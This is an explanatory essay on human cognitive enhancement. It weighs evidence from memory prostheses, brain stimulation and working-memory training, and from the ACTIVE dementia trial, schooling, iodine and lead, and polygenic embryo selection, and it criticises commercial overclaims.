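In the hippocampus, cells in an area called CA3 send signals to cells in another area, CA1, which pass the result on. If a model can predict CA1's activity from CA3's preceding activity, a device could in principle replace a damaged connection between them. Researchers first tried this in rats. According to USC, where engineers developed the model, rats failed a memory task when the researchers blocked CA1. The researchers then used the model's predictions to restore the missing signals.

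In people, researchers first record from individual cells in CA3 and CA1 while the patient does a picture-matching task. The patient sees a picture, waits, and then picks it out from a group of two to eight. The researchers fit a model that predicts when each CA1 cell will fire from the recent firing of all the recorded CA3 cells. The model is nonlinear, so two CA3 cells firing together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Some days later, the patient does the task again with new trials. As each picture appears, electrodes in CA1 deliver four seconds of pulses in the pattern that the model associates with correct answers, at no more than 20 pulses a second.

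*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reported the first human trial, in which eight epilepsy patients improved their performance on the matching task by 37%. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) gives a range of 35 to 37% over baseline and describes the trial as a pilot study. The gain is the largest from any method that records a patient's brain activity first, but eight patients are too few to estimate its size reliably.

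Roeder and colleagues followed it with an analysis of 25 patients from the same pool. Some received pulses from the original model, some from a simpler version with one fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools, and a few from both. Every patient also had trials with no stimulation and trials with a "wrong" pattern, which was either random or from another category. At least 15 minutes after the matching task, the researchers tested whether patients could still recognise the pictures.

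| Memory before surgery | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired (12 patients) | 61.9% correct | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| Normal (12 patients) | 76.1% correct | 83.0% | 75.9% |

The wrong patterns are a good control because they also put current into the hippocampus. In the five patients with impaired memory who received the original model's pulses, accuracy averaged 73% with those pulses, 55% with no stimulation and 40% with a random pattern. If those averages hold up in more people, the arrangement of the pulses matters a great deal.

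Roeder and colleagues wanted to learn whether the prosthesis would help people with a history of head injury. Accuracy rose by 14.8% in patients with no head injury, 15.8% in those with repeated milder injuries and 14.1% in those with a serious one. These overall figures do not support the claim in their abstract that patients with a history of head injury benefited more. Three patients who had both a serious injury and poor memory improved by 46%, while four with a serious injury and normal memory did not improve at all, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

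The researchers also excluded one category of picture, buildings, from the analysis. Category-based stimulation had always reduced performance on those trials, and the researchers argued that the category was badly defined because it ranged from houses to bridges. They may be right, but excluding the trials on which the stimulation did worst makes it look more effective.

### A model of one person

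The classifier and the prosthesis both depend on a model fitted to one patient's recordings, not on a theory of memory. The classifiers use the fact that high-frequency activity tends to rise and low-frequency activity to fall when someone is storing a word well. A device can use this pattern to time stimulation, but the pattern doesn't explain how the brain stores a word. The CA3–CA1 model is closer to the brain's machinery because it predicts the firing of single cells, but its parameters describe the cells near one patient's electrodes and would be of little use in another patient.

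A model must also be fitted to recordings of successful remembering. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be enough for people whose memory was failing before anyone could record normal activity. The same requirement may limit enhancement. A model fitted to a person's best moments can be used to try to make other moments more like them, but its design provides no way to produce a better memory than that person has ever had.

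These results still required general knowledge of the brain. Researchers knew to record from the hippocampus and the temporal cortex, and they knew that CA3 sends signals to CA1. But they could not work out from that knowledge which pulses to deliver. In the largest study, memory got worse when researchers gave everyone the same fixed train of pulses.

### What people with good memories gain

Most of the benefit in these studies goes to people who remember poorly. In Roeder and colleagues' trial, patients with impaired memory gained about 14 percentage points, twice as much as those with normal memory. With stimulation, the impaired group scored 75.5%, almost exactly what the normal group scored without it. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since someone who already gets 85% right has little room to improve.

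*Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, preprint, March 2026) found a similar difference with closed-loop stimulation, in 61 sessions with 50 patients. Well-timed pulses raised recall by 12.4% on average, while randomly timed ones had almost no effect. Patients who normally recalled less than about 30% of the words improved by 21.5%, while those who recalled more improved by only 2.8%, which was not significant.

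Some of that contrast could be an artefact. The researchers measured improvement against each patient's score on lists without stimulation, and they seem to have used the same kind of score to classify patients as having a poor memory. Suppose a patient usually recalls 30% of the words but has bad luck on the unstimulated lists and scores 25%. If the patient then scores the usual 30% on the stimulated lists, that would look like a gain of 20%, even if the current did nothing. Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern among patients who received randomly timed pulses, which suggests that chance is not the whole explanation, although there were only 22 of those sessions.

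These experiments also tested only memory for words and pictures over a few minutes or an hour. None tested whether stimulation helps people reason, or remember a lecture a month later. Mo and colleagues exclude enhancement from their review of memory prostheses because there is no ethical consensus about it. A healthy person would have to accept brain surgery for a benefit that nobody has measured in healthy people. If that benefit were as small as the 2.8% that Zhang and colleagues found in patients with better memories, someone who normally recalls five words from a list of 12 would recall one extra word in about every seven lists.

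## Brain training and the problem of transfer

Brain training is repeated practice on exercises, usually on a computer, that are meant to strengthen a general mental ability. It requires no drugs or surgery. The best-known form is meant to improve reasoning.

The argument for brain training is that exercising working memory should raise fluid intelligence. Practice changes synapses even in adults, so an ability that people exercise hard enough should improve. People who can hold and update more information in working memory also tend to have higher fluid intelligence, meaning they are better at unfamiliar puzzles. To complete a grid of shapes, for example, someone has to keep several possible rules in mind while checking them.

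### The n-back task and the 2008 result

The usual exercise is the n-back task. A person hears a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter is the same as the one n steps earlier. Suppose n is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, M, T, M. The person should respond to the second K and the second M, because each matches the letter two steps earlier, but not to the second T, which comes three steps after the first.

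In the dual version, a square also jumps around a screen, and the person must track its positions in the same way while listening to the letters. The program raises n when the person does well and lowers it when they make too many mistakes, so the task stays difficult.

The psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues used the dual version in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008). Young adults trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and most took a pattern-completion test before and after. The trained groups improved more on this test than untrained people, and those who trained longer gained more. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that people could raise their fluid intelligence without practising intelligence tests, which would be a very valuable form of far transfer. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports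 that training accounted for 7% of the variation in intelligence scores.

Chance alone would be unlikely to produce the link between longer training and larger gains, but the link may not be due to the training itself. People who trained for 19 days also had more contact with the researchers than those who trained for 8, and may have had stronger hopes of a better score.

### Why the control group matters

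The control group in 2008 was passive, which means that its members only took the tests twice. This allows for the fact that people usually do better on a test the second time. It doesn't allow for the other effects of spending weeks in a training programme, such as getting used to concentrating at a computer, or expecting to improve and trying harder as a result. The gains in the two groups are roughly:

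trained group = familiarity with the test + expectation and effort + real improvement

passive control group = familiarity with the test

The difference in gains between a group that does brain training and one that does nothing combines real improvement with the effects of expectation and effort. An active control group, which practises something else, solves this problem if its members expect to improve as much as the trained group does.

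*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (Thompson, Waskom and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment with both kinds of control. Young adults were matched in pairs by age, gender and reasoning score, then one of each pair was randomly assigned to the dual n-back task and the other to a game of tracking several moving objects. A third group did not train. The two training groups did 20 sessions over four weeks, and the n-back sessions lasted about 40 minutes.

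| Test | n-back group (20 people) | Object-tracking group (19) | No training (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-back accuracy | 1.09 → 2.60 | 1.14 → 1.38 | 1.15 → 1.41 |
| Object-tracking speed | 6.28 → 7.19 | 6.76 → 14.3 | 6.13 → 6.36 |
| Remembering items while checking sums | 47.4 → 58.5 | 47.0 → 51.7 | 51.6 → 60.1 |
| Vocabulary | 14.5 → 16.1 | 14.3 → 15.9 | 13.7 → 15.4 |
| Pattern completion, out of 17 | 13.3 → 13.2 | 13.6 → 13.3 | 13.3 → 12.7 |

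Each trained group became much better at the task it had practised, and the improvement lasted at least six months. Neither group's training improved fluid intelligence, or even performance on other working-memory tests. The n-back group gained 11 points at remembering items while checking sums, but the untrained group gained 8.5, so the gain is not good evidence of transfer. Vocabulary scores also rose by similar amounts in all three groups, presumably because people had seen the test before.

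With about 20 people per group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The volunteers also had an average IQ of around 120, so they may have had less to gain than most people. But other trials had similar results. Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, had an active control group practice finding targets on a screen, and found that neither exercise improved fluid intelligence. In *Limited training and transfer effects in older and young adults*, young adults improved at harder levels of the n-back task after 12 sessions, but neither they nor the older participants improved on other tasks.

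More practice does not seem to produce transfer either. *Training Working Memory for Two Years* found that working memory improved, but neither fluid nor crystallised intelligence changed significantly.

Thompson and colleagues also describe some more favourable results. In one study, the children who improved on the trained task also improved on a test of fluid intelligence. This is weak evidence of transfer, because children who tried harder or were learning faster anyway might have improved on both.

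### Why a correlation does not guarantee transfer

Before training, n-back accuracy and pattern-completion scores in Thompson and colleagues' trial had a correlation of 0.50. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0.50 is fairly strong for two such different tests. But suppose that each score has two parts:

n-back score = shared ability + skill at the n-back task

reasoning score = shared ability + skill at the reasoning test

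People differ in an ability that both the n-back task and reasoning tests draw on, so those who do well on one tend to do well on the other. But practice might improve only their skill at the n-back task, for example by teaching them a rhythm for rehearsing the letters. Their n-back scores would then rise without any change in their reasoning. Similarly, good Scrabble players may tend to have large vocabularies, but a player who memorises the permitted two-letter words will score more points without becoming more articulate.

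If the correlation meant that improving at n-back caused better reasoning, each gain of one standard deviation on the n-back task should raise the reasoning score by roughly half a standard deviation. In the trial, the n-back group improved by about 2.7 standard deviations more than the untrained group, so its pattern-completion score should have risen by nearly 3 points more. The actual difference was 0.5 points and was not statistically significant.

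In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues also found that practice improved performance on similar memory tasks with different materials but not on tests of fluid intelligence.

The argument from plasticity has a similar gap. Long-term potentiation strengthens the particular synapses that have been active, so it can explain why people get better at what they practise. But it gives no reason to expect improvement on tasks that use other synapses, or the same ones in a different pattern. Transfer should depend on how much of the circuitry that changes during practice is also used in the new task, which nobody can yet measure in a person's brain.

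### Near and far transfer in pooled trials

Meta-analyses mostly show that training improves performance on tasks similar to those practiced. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* combined six earlier meta-analyses of people aged 18 to 55 and found an average gain in working memory of 0.335 standard deviations (95% interval 0.223 to 0.447). The training included mindfulness, physical activity and video games as well as memory exercises. There were no significant differences between these types, although six meta-analyses are too few to rule differences out.

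The disagreement is about far transfer. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, a later meta-analysis with the same main title as the 2008 paper, pooled 20 n-back studies of healthy adults and found a small but significant gain in fluid intelligence. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* covered 87 publications and many more kinds of training. It found reliable gains in working memory immediately after training, but no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic.

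Results from older people show how much the estimates vary. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* (Attarha, de Figueiredo Pelegrino and colleagues, 2025) cites two of the more favourable meta-analyses, by Basak and colleagues and by Mewborn and colleagues. The table compares their results with pooled results for working-memory training alone.

| Older adults | Near transfer | Far transfer |
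|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues, healthy participants | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Mewborn and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Working-memory training | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Working-memory training, active controls only | – | −0.01 |

A far-transfer effect of 0.22 would be about as large as methylphenidate's overall effect in healthy people. But in trials of working-memory training, far transfer disappears when the control group also does an exercise. Expectation and effort could produce that pattern. The control exercise might also improve reasoning a little and hide a real benefit of the training, but Thompson and colleagues found no advantage for either exercise over no training.

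The newest evidence concerns people with mild cognitive impairment, who have more room to improve than healthy people. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* pooled five trials that tested people at least 12 weeks after training ended and found a far-transfer effect of 0.02 (−0.26 to 0.29). In three trials that measured everyday functioning soon after training, the average effect was −0.16, which slightly favoured the controls but was not significant. The trials are few, and the intervals are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

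Other hobbies and exercises have not done much better. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a review for sports scientists, draws on a meta-analysis of meta-analyses that also covered video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise, and found small or null far-transfer effects. Adding a weak electrical current during practice has not clearly produced transfer either. Far transfer may still be possible, since years of schooling do raise intelligence-test scores, but schooling is much longer and more varied than a few weeks of one exercise.

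### ACTIVE and the risk of dementia

The strongest evidence for a lasting benefit comes from an American trial, Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly (ACTIVE). In 1998 and 1999, researchers recruited 2,802 independently living people aged 65 or over and randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of training or to a no-contact control group. *Machine Learning Approach for Predicting Older Adults' Responsiveness to Cognitive Training Interventions* (Vargek, Karakatič and Bakračevič, 2026) reports about 700 people in each group.

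The training took up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. One group learned memory techniques, another learned to find the pattern in a series, and the third practised visual speed on a computer. In the speed exercise, described in NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026), people had to identify an object that flashed up in the middle of the screen while also noticing a target near the edge. As they improved, the images appeared for less time. A second random draw, among people in the three groups who had completed at least eight sessions, decided who could attend booster sessions. There were up to four of these about a year after the trial began and up to four about three years after.

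Immediately after training, 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group had reliably improved at the ability they had practised. The speed and reasoning gains were still detectable ten years later, but they were largely confined to the trained ability. In *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING*, which presents work from the trial, Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) acknowledge that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

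The training may have had some practical benefits. Trained participants reported less difficulty with daily tasks ten years later, and those in the speed group had caused fewer car crashes six years after the training. Driving may be a case of fairly near transfer, because a driver also has to watch the road ahead while noticing things at the edge of vision. The speed group had discussed in their sessions how the training might help them drive.

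The dementia results have attracted the most attention. At ten years, the speed group had a 29% lower risk of dementia than the controls, according to *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population*. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers identified dementia from interviews and test performance rather than doctors' diagnoses.

*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) extended the follow-up to 20 years, the longest so far. It used insurance claims from Medicare, the American public health programme for older people, to identify which of 2,021 participants had been diagnosed with dementia. The hazard ratios in the table below compare a trained group's rate of new diagnoses with the control group's, so 0.75 means a rate 25% lower.

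| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 48.7% | – |
| Memory training | 44.8% | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Reasoning training | 44.4% | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) |
| Speed training | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed training with boosters | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Speed training, eligible for boosters but not selected | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |

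None of the three kinds of training made a significant difference overall. The rates in the trained groups were almost identical, so there is little sign that speed training as a whole did more than the others. Press coverage focused on the 25% reduction among people who had speed training with boosters. NIH, which funded the work, drew a favourable conclusion from the same subgroup.

The statistician Baptiste Leurent, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, objects that this comparison is unfair because the control group included everybody, whereas the booster group included only people who had been well enough to finish most of their training. The trial's figures support his concern, since 51.9% of those who did not complete enough sessions were later diagnosed with dementia, compared with 43.4% of those who did.

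Leurent also points out that the researchers compared six subgroups with the controls without correcting for multiple comparisons. The interval for the booster group corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, but a simple correction for six comparisons would require a value below about 0.008. The public analysis plan did not mention boosters. Coe and colleagues call the omission inadvertent and note that boosters had been part of the trial's design from the beginning.

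The trial assigned boosters at random among people who finished their speed training, which allows a fairer comparison. Those assigned to boosters had a 19% lower rate of diagnosis than those who weren't, with an interval from 34% lower to no difference. This comparison avoids Leurent's objection about who finished the training and is the best evidence that the boosters had an effect, but the result is borderline. If boosters help by adding to the original training, that training should also have had some benefit by itself, but people who had it without boosters did no better than the controls.

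Even if the effect is real, it may not be an enhancement. Delaying dementia would be more valuable than adding a few points to a test score, but it would preserve an ability rather than raise it. Medicare records also can't show whether the training slowed the underlying disease or helped people cope with it longer before anyone noticed.

Vargek and colleagues used the trial's data to predict which people would benefit from which training. Their models predicted far transfer poorly. The results also suggested that people with better initial abilities would respond to more kinds of training, which is the reverse of the usual pattern with stimulants and implanted electrodes.

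### Commercial interests

In January 2016 the maker of the brain-training programme Lumosity agreed to pay $2 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges of deceptive advertising. The commission said the company lacked evidence for its claims that the games improved performance at work and school or protected against cognitive decline.

Posit Science now sells the speed exercise from ACTIVE as part of a subscription programme called BrainHQ. Karlene Ball, one of the researchers on the 20-year study, owns stock in the company and works for it as a consultant. A company page (BrainHQ, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Henry Mahncke, as saying that speed training with boosters "is the cause" and a lower risk of dementia "is the effect". The study's borderline result for boosters does not justify that much confidence, although random assignment makes the study better evidence than a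 survey of people's habits.

### INHANCE and the acetylcholine marker

Posit Science employees also helped run INHANCE, the trial that Attarha and colleagues report. The researchers looked for a biological explanation of the benefits attributed to speed training. Acetylcholine helps regulate attention and learning, and the system that produces it declines with age. Before a neuron can release acetylcholine, a transporter protein has to load it into vesicles. The researchers injected participants with a radioactive tracer that sticks to this protein and used a brain scanner to measure how much tracer collected in each region.

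The trial included 92 healthy people aged 65 or over. Half did two speed exercises at home, for a planned 35 hours over ten weeks, and half played games similar to Solitaire and Candy Crush. Both groups used the same website or app, and the consent form described both programmes as cognitive training. This made the games group a much better control than ACTIVE's.

The main outcome was tracer binding in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in attention. Binding rose by a statistically significant 2.3% in the speed group (p = 0.03) and by a non-significant 0.7% in the games group. Attarha and colleagues compare the 2.3% rise with the 2.5% that people typically lose in a decade of ageing. However, the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.28), so the trial did not establish that speed training raised binding more than ordinary games did. One of three smaller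 areas within the region did show a significant difference between the groups, but none of the 14 other regions and groupings that the researchers examined did, so that result could easily be due to chance.

Mahncke says on the BrainHQ page that the training "uniquely increases the production of acetylcholine". But the scan measures the transporter protein, not how much acetylcholine neurons make or release. "Uniquely" would also require a clear difference between the training group and the games group, and the main comparison showed none.

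The trial's results on ability fit the earlier pattern. The speed group improved more than the games group, by 1.53 standard deviations on a test based on one of its two exercises and 0.90 on a test based on the other. On separate tests of attention and mental control, its advantage was 0.05 standard deviations (−0.26 to 0.36).

Attarha and colleagues suggest that the most able participants had little room to improve on those tests. When they divided people by their scores on a screening test, the lower-scoring half of the speed group did improve at attention and control, although not demonstrably more than similar people who played games. Speed training made no difference to the marker in these low scorers. It raised the marker more than games did among high scorers, but their performance did not improve. These subgroups are small, but the results don't support the idea that a rise in the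 marker makes people think better.

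## Cognitive gains that needed no knowledge of the brain

Drugs, electric currents, electrodes and computer exercises have added at most a few IQ points to healthy people. Whether that is a poor result depends on what other methods achieve. Longer schooling, iodised salt and lead-free petrol have all raised test scores, and introducing them required no knowledge of how synapses work.

### A year of school

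People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, but children who score well also tend to stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates from studies with more than 600,000 participants. Each study used one of three methods to separate the effect of schooling from the effect of ability.

| Method | What researchers compare | Average age at the test | IQ points per extra year |
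|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | people with similar scores in youth who then had more or less education | 63 | 1.2 |
| Change in the law | people who had to stay in school longer and people who did not | 48 | 2.1 |
| School-entry date | children close in age but a school year apart | 10 | 5.2 |

Between 1955 and 1972, the Norwegian government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in some municipalities earlier than in others. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes the timing as essentially random, so how long a boy spent in school depended partly on where he lived. At about 19, young men took an intelligence test for military service, which gave researchers scores for more than 100,000 of them.

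Many boys would have stayed in school without the reform, so the researchers divided the change in average scores by the change in average schooling. Suppose the reform added half a year to the average boy's schooling and 1.85 points to his score. These numbers are invented, but they give the researchers' actual estimate of 1.85 / 0.5 = 3.7 points per year of schooling. The method assumes that the reform affected scores only by keeping boys in school. If municipalities hired better teachers at the same time, 3.7 is too high.

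The other two methods have larger problems. Comparisons based on school-entry dates use tests taken in childhood, and many of them cover material that schools teach directly. The effect was 6.2 points on tests of subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this type that followed the children into adulthood.

Comparisons based on an earlier test depend on how accurate that test was. If two 12-year-olds both score 110 and only one later goes to university, that one was probably slightly more able than the score indicated, so some of the later difference between them is not due to university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* allowed for this inaccuracy and found a smaller benefit from higher education.

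The estimate of about 2 points from changes in the law is therefore the most useful, though it applies mainly to people who would otherwise have left school as early as they could. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* estimated a similar gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, a year by treating genetic variants associated with longer education as a natural lottery. That evidence is weaker because some of the variants may affect intelligence directly.

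Two points is 0.14 standard deviations, about the same as modafinil's effect and less than methylphenidate's. But a pill wears off within a day or so, and in the studies of changes in the law, the benefit of schooling was no smaller at age 71 than at 18. People also spend many years in school. If the gains add up, ten years would have a far larger effect than any drug, although Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous test of whether they do.

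Schooling also seems to produce the gains on reasoning tests that brain training does not. In the studies of changes in the law, an extra year of school raised scores on fluid tests (which here included tests of memory and speed) by about 2.3 points. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, found that schooling improved working memory, fluid intelligence and crystallised intelligence in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. The benefit did not depend on family background or on the children's genetic scores for cognition. However, most studies measure performance on particular tests, so schooling may improve many separate skills rather than one general ability.

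Researchers do not know which parts of schooling produce the effect. Candidates include practice in abstract reasoning, training in concentration and the teaching of material that appears in the tests. Neuroscience has contributed little here either. *Converging Cognitive Enhancements* (2006) noted that it had so far given education few tools teachers could use directly.

### Iodine and lead

The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that guide the growth of a fetus's brain. A severe shortage during pregnancy can leave a child with a lasting intellectual disability, and a milder one can lower test scores without causing obvious illness. In pooled comparisons, severely deficient communities score about 12 or 13 IQ points lower than those with enough iodine, a gap roughly four times methylphenidate's overall effect. Deficient communities also tend to be poor and remote, so iodine may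 not explain the whole gap. But iodine deficiency clearly causes some of the harm, because injections of iodised oil before pregnancy prevented the most severe form of the disability in a controlled trial in Papua New Guinea in the 1960s.

Switzerland and the United States began to iodise salt in the 1920s. They did it to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid in the neck, and any gain in intelligence was largely a by-product. Iodising salt costs a few cents per person per year.

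Lead harms the developing brain at doses too low to make a child visibly ill. An increase in a child's blood lead from about 2 to 10 micrograms per decilitre is associated with a loss of roughly 4 IQ points, even after researchers allow for the mother's intelligence and the home environment. Further increases do less damage per microgram. American preschool children averaged about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s and now average less than 1. If the association is causal, removing lead from petrol, paint and food cans has prevented a loss of around 5 IQ points in the average child.

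Governments removed lead from petrol partly because it ruined catalytic converters, the devices that clean exhaust gases. Laboratory studies have since found that lead interferes with NMDA receptors, among many other targets. This helps to explain how lead harms cognition, but regulators did not need the explanation to act. Such cognitive gains matter a great deal across a population. Bostrom cites an economic model, developed to estimate the cost of lead, in which one extra IQ point raises income by 2.1% for men and 3.6% for women.

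### A century of rising scores

Average performance on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, by about 2.5 IQ points a decade in most Western countries. The rise is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. It is easy to overlook because test publishers periodically reset the average to 100.

At that rate, scores rise by 25 points in a century. An average person at the start of the century would score 75 by the standards at its end, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn did not believe that most people's great-grandparents had been that limited. He argued that modern life had taught people to think in the abstract categories that tests reward. A modern person who is asked what dogs and rabbits have in common answers that both are mammals. Someone in 1900 might have answered that you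 use dogs to hunt rabbits, which shows practical knowledge of the animals but earns no marks.

Bostrom similarly thinks that most of the rise reflects a change in which specific abilities people develop rather than an increase in general fluid intelligence. But some of the largest gains came on pattern-completion tests, which psychologists had regarded as among the best measures of fluid intelligence. Either people became better at reasoning, or these tests depend more on learned habits than psychologists had thought. If the tests do depend more on learned habits, the evidence that schooling improves fluid intelligence is also weaker, since much of it comes from tests of the same kind.

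The Flynn effect also overlaps with the other gains. If each year of schooling adds 2 IQ points and these effects accumulate, five more years of schooling would account for 10 points of the rise. Better nutrition and less disease may account for more. In some countries, including Norway and Denmark, scores have stopped rising or fallen since the 1990s, and researchers disagree about why.

### Sleep and exercise

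Sleep and exercise can help adults, for whom it is too late to get more iodine in childhood. Caviola and Faber (2015), in *Pills or Push-Ups?*, compared caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil with sleep, physical exercise and computer training. They found moderate benefits from all of them and concluded that the drugs were no more effective than the non-drug methods.

People remember new material better if they sleep after learning it, even if they are not short of sleep. The effect is moderate for facts and events but can be very large for skills. Naps of as little as six minutes can help some kinds of memory. A short bout of exercise also improves memory, with what Caviola and Faber call a medium effect size, and some of the benefits can last up to 48 hours.

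The comparison is rough because few experiments have tested a drug directly against sleep or exercise, and Caviola and Faber had no pooled figures covering all the methods. They also accepted some computer-training results that later trials have not supported. Exercise trials are as hard to blind as brain-training trials. Someone who sleeps well and runs three times a week presumably already has much of the benefit.

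### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection uses detailed biological data, but no theory of how the brain works. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic can take a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from many genetic variants. The parents can then choose to implant the embryo with the highest score.

A variant is a place in the genome where people differ. Everyone carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a particular version of each variant. Researchers compare the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and give each variant a weight according to how strongly it goes with higher or lower results. The score is a weighted sum:

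score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant, and each w is that variant's weight. The weights are tiny, so a useful score needs thousands of variants. In *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, the geneticist Ralph Porneso (2026) points out that almost all of the variants lie in stretches of DNA with no known function. A clinic can therefore rank embryos without anyone knowing what the variants do in a neuron.

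The expected advantage of the top-scoring embryo over an average one is roughly

gain = best of n × r × s

The best of n is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve falls, on average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The standard deviation of IQ among siblings, s, is smaller than the population's 15 points because siblings resemble each other. If their IQs correlate at 0.5, s is 15 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 10.6 points.

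The last quantity, r, is the correlation between polygenic score and IQ within a family. It is usually lower than the correlation among unrelated people, because the score partly reflects ancestry and the home that parents provide, which do not differ between embryos of the same couple. For one of the strongest current scores, r is about 0.36 on a short reasoning test, or about 0.45 after correcting for the imprecision of such a short test. Employees of a company that sells embryo testing produced both estimates. They tested the score on siblings whose data they had not used to build it, but they have kept its weights secret, so outsiders cannot check the score.

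With ten embryos, the corrected figure gives a gain of 1.54 × 0.45 × 10.6, or about 7.3 IQ points. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, found a much smaller gain with the best polygenic score then available.

| Polygenic score | Correlation with IQ | Gain from five embryos | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 score, from Karavani and colleagues | 0.21 (unrelated people) | about 2.5 points | about 3 points |
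| Current score, on a short test | 0.36 | 4.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Current score, corrected for imprecision | 0.45 | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |

Sceptics and companies disagree less about the average gain than one might expect. The Infinitesimal's critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimated that even an ideal score of this type would add only about 6 points with ten embryos. That is almost exactly what the current score gives without the correction. Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 would only about double the gain.

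Advertising can make the same numbers look bigger. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the American company Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain from selection would be only about 7 points, because parents who did not select would get an average embryo. According to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026), the American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for IQ. The company plans to appeal.

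The outcome for any one child is also uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered a favourable case with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ. The selected child's expected IQ was 106, but the 95% range ran from 88 to 125, and the child had about a one in four chance of scoring below 100.

The practical gain may be much smaller than the calculated one. A typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos, older women have fewer, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth. Most of the data behind the scores come from people of European ancestry. Among African American children, the current score keeps about two-thirds of its predictive strength, which would reduce a gain of 7.3 points to about 5.

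Choosing for one trait can also change others. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, which discusses the 2019 paper, warns that genetic tendencies towards higher IQ are correlated with risks of autism and anorexia. Newer data on American children aged 9 and 10 show no increase in autistic traits with higher scores, but most people who develop anorexia do so after that age.

The most basic objection is that no one has measured the result. All the evidence so far comes from unselected adults and children, and *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* explains why such evidence may mislead.

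*Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* notes that the relationship between a polygenic score and a trait may change if the environment changes. Porneso gives the extreme example of weights based on the educational achievements of sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing about educational achievement today. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated that current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic embryo screening.

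Embryo selection also doesn't make anyone smarter in the sense of raising an existing person's performance. It changes which child is born.

### Paper, computers and institutions

Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it with pencil and paper, and a calculator does it instantly. Bostrom argues that information technology and cultural organisation have extended human thinking more than any change inside the head. His examples include pen and paper, search engines, and institutions such as peer review and markets, which combine the knowledge of many people.

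These tools take over tasks that brains do badly. Writing stores information without loss, and software keeps track of many items at once. Bostrom, writing in 2006, thought this left people to link information into usable ideas, which machines could not yet do for them. Institutions also have limits, because members of a growing group spend more time coordinating, and at some point adding a person can make a closely connected group less productive.

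These tools count as cognitive enhancement only under the broader definition, since a person who puts down the calculator is no better at arithmetic than before. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants the right answer, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a mind can improve its own workings, because a calculator doesn't change them.

### How much of this is repair?

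Several of the larger gains came from giving brains better inputs, removing something harmful or choosing by results. Reformers could measure the outcome and act on it without knowing how the change affected the brain. Other kinds of knowledge still mattered. Iodised salt depended on an understanding of the thyroid, and polygenic scores depend on modern genetics and statistics.

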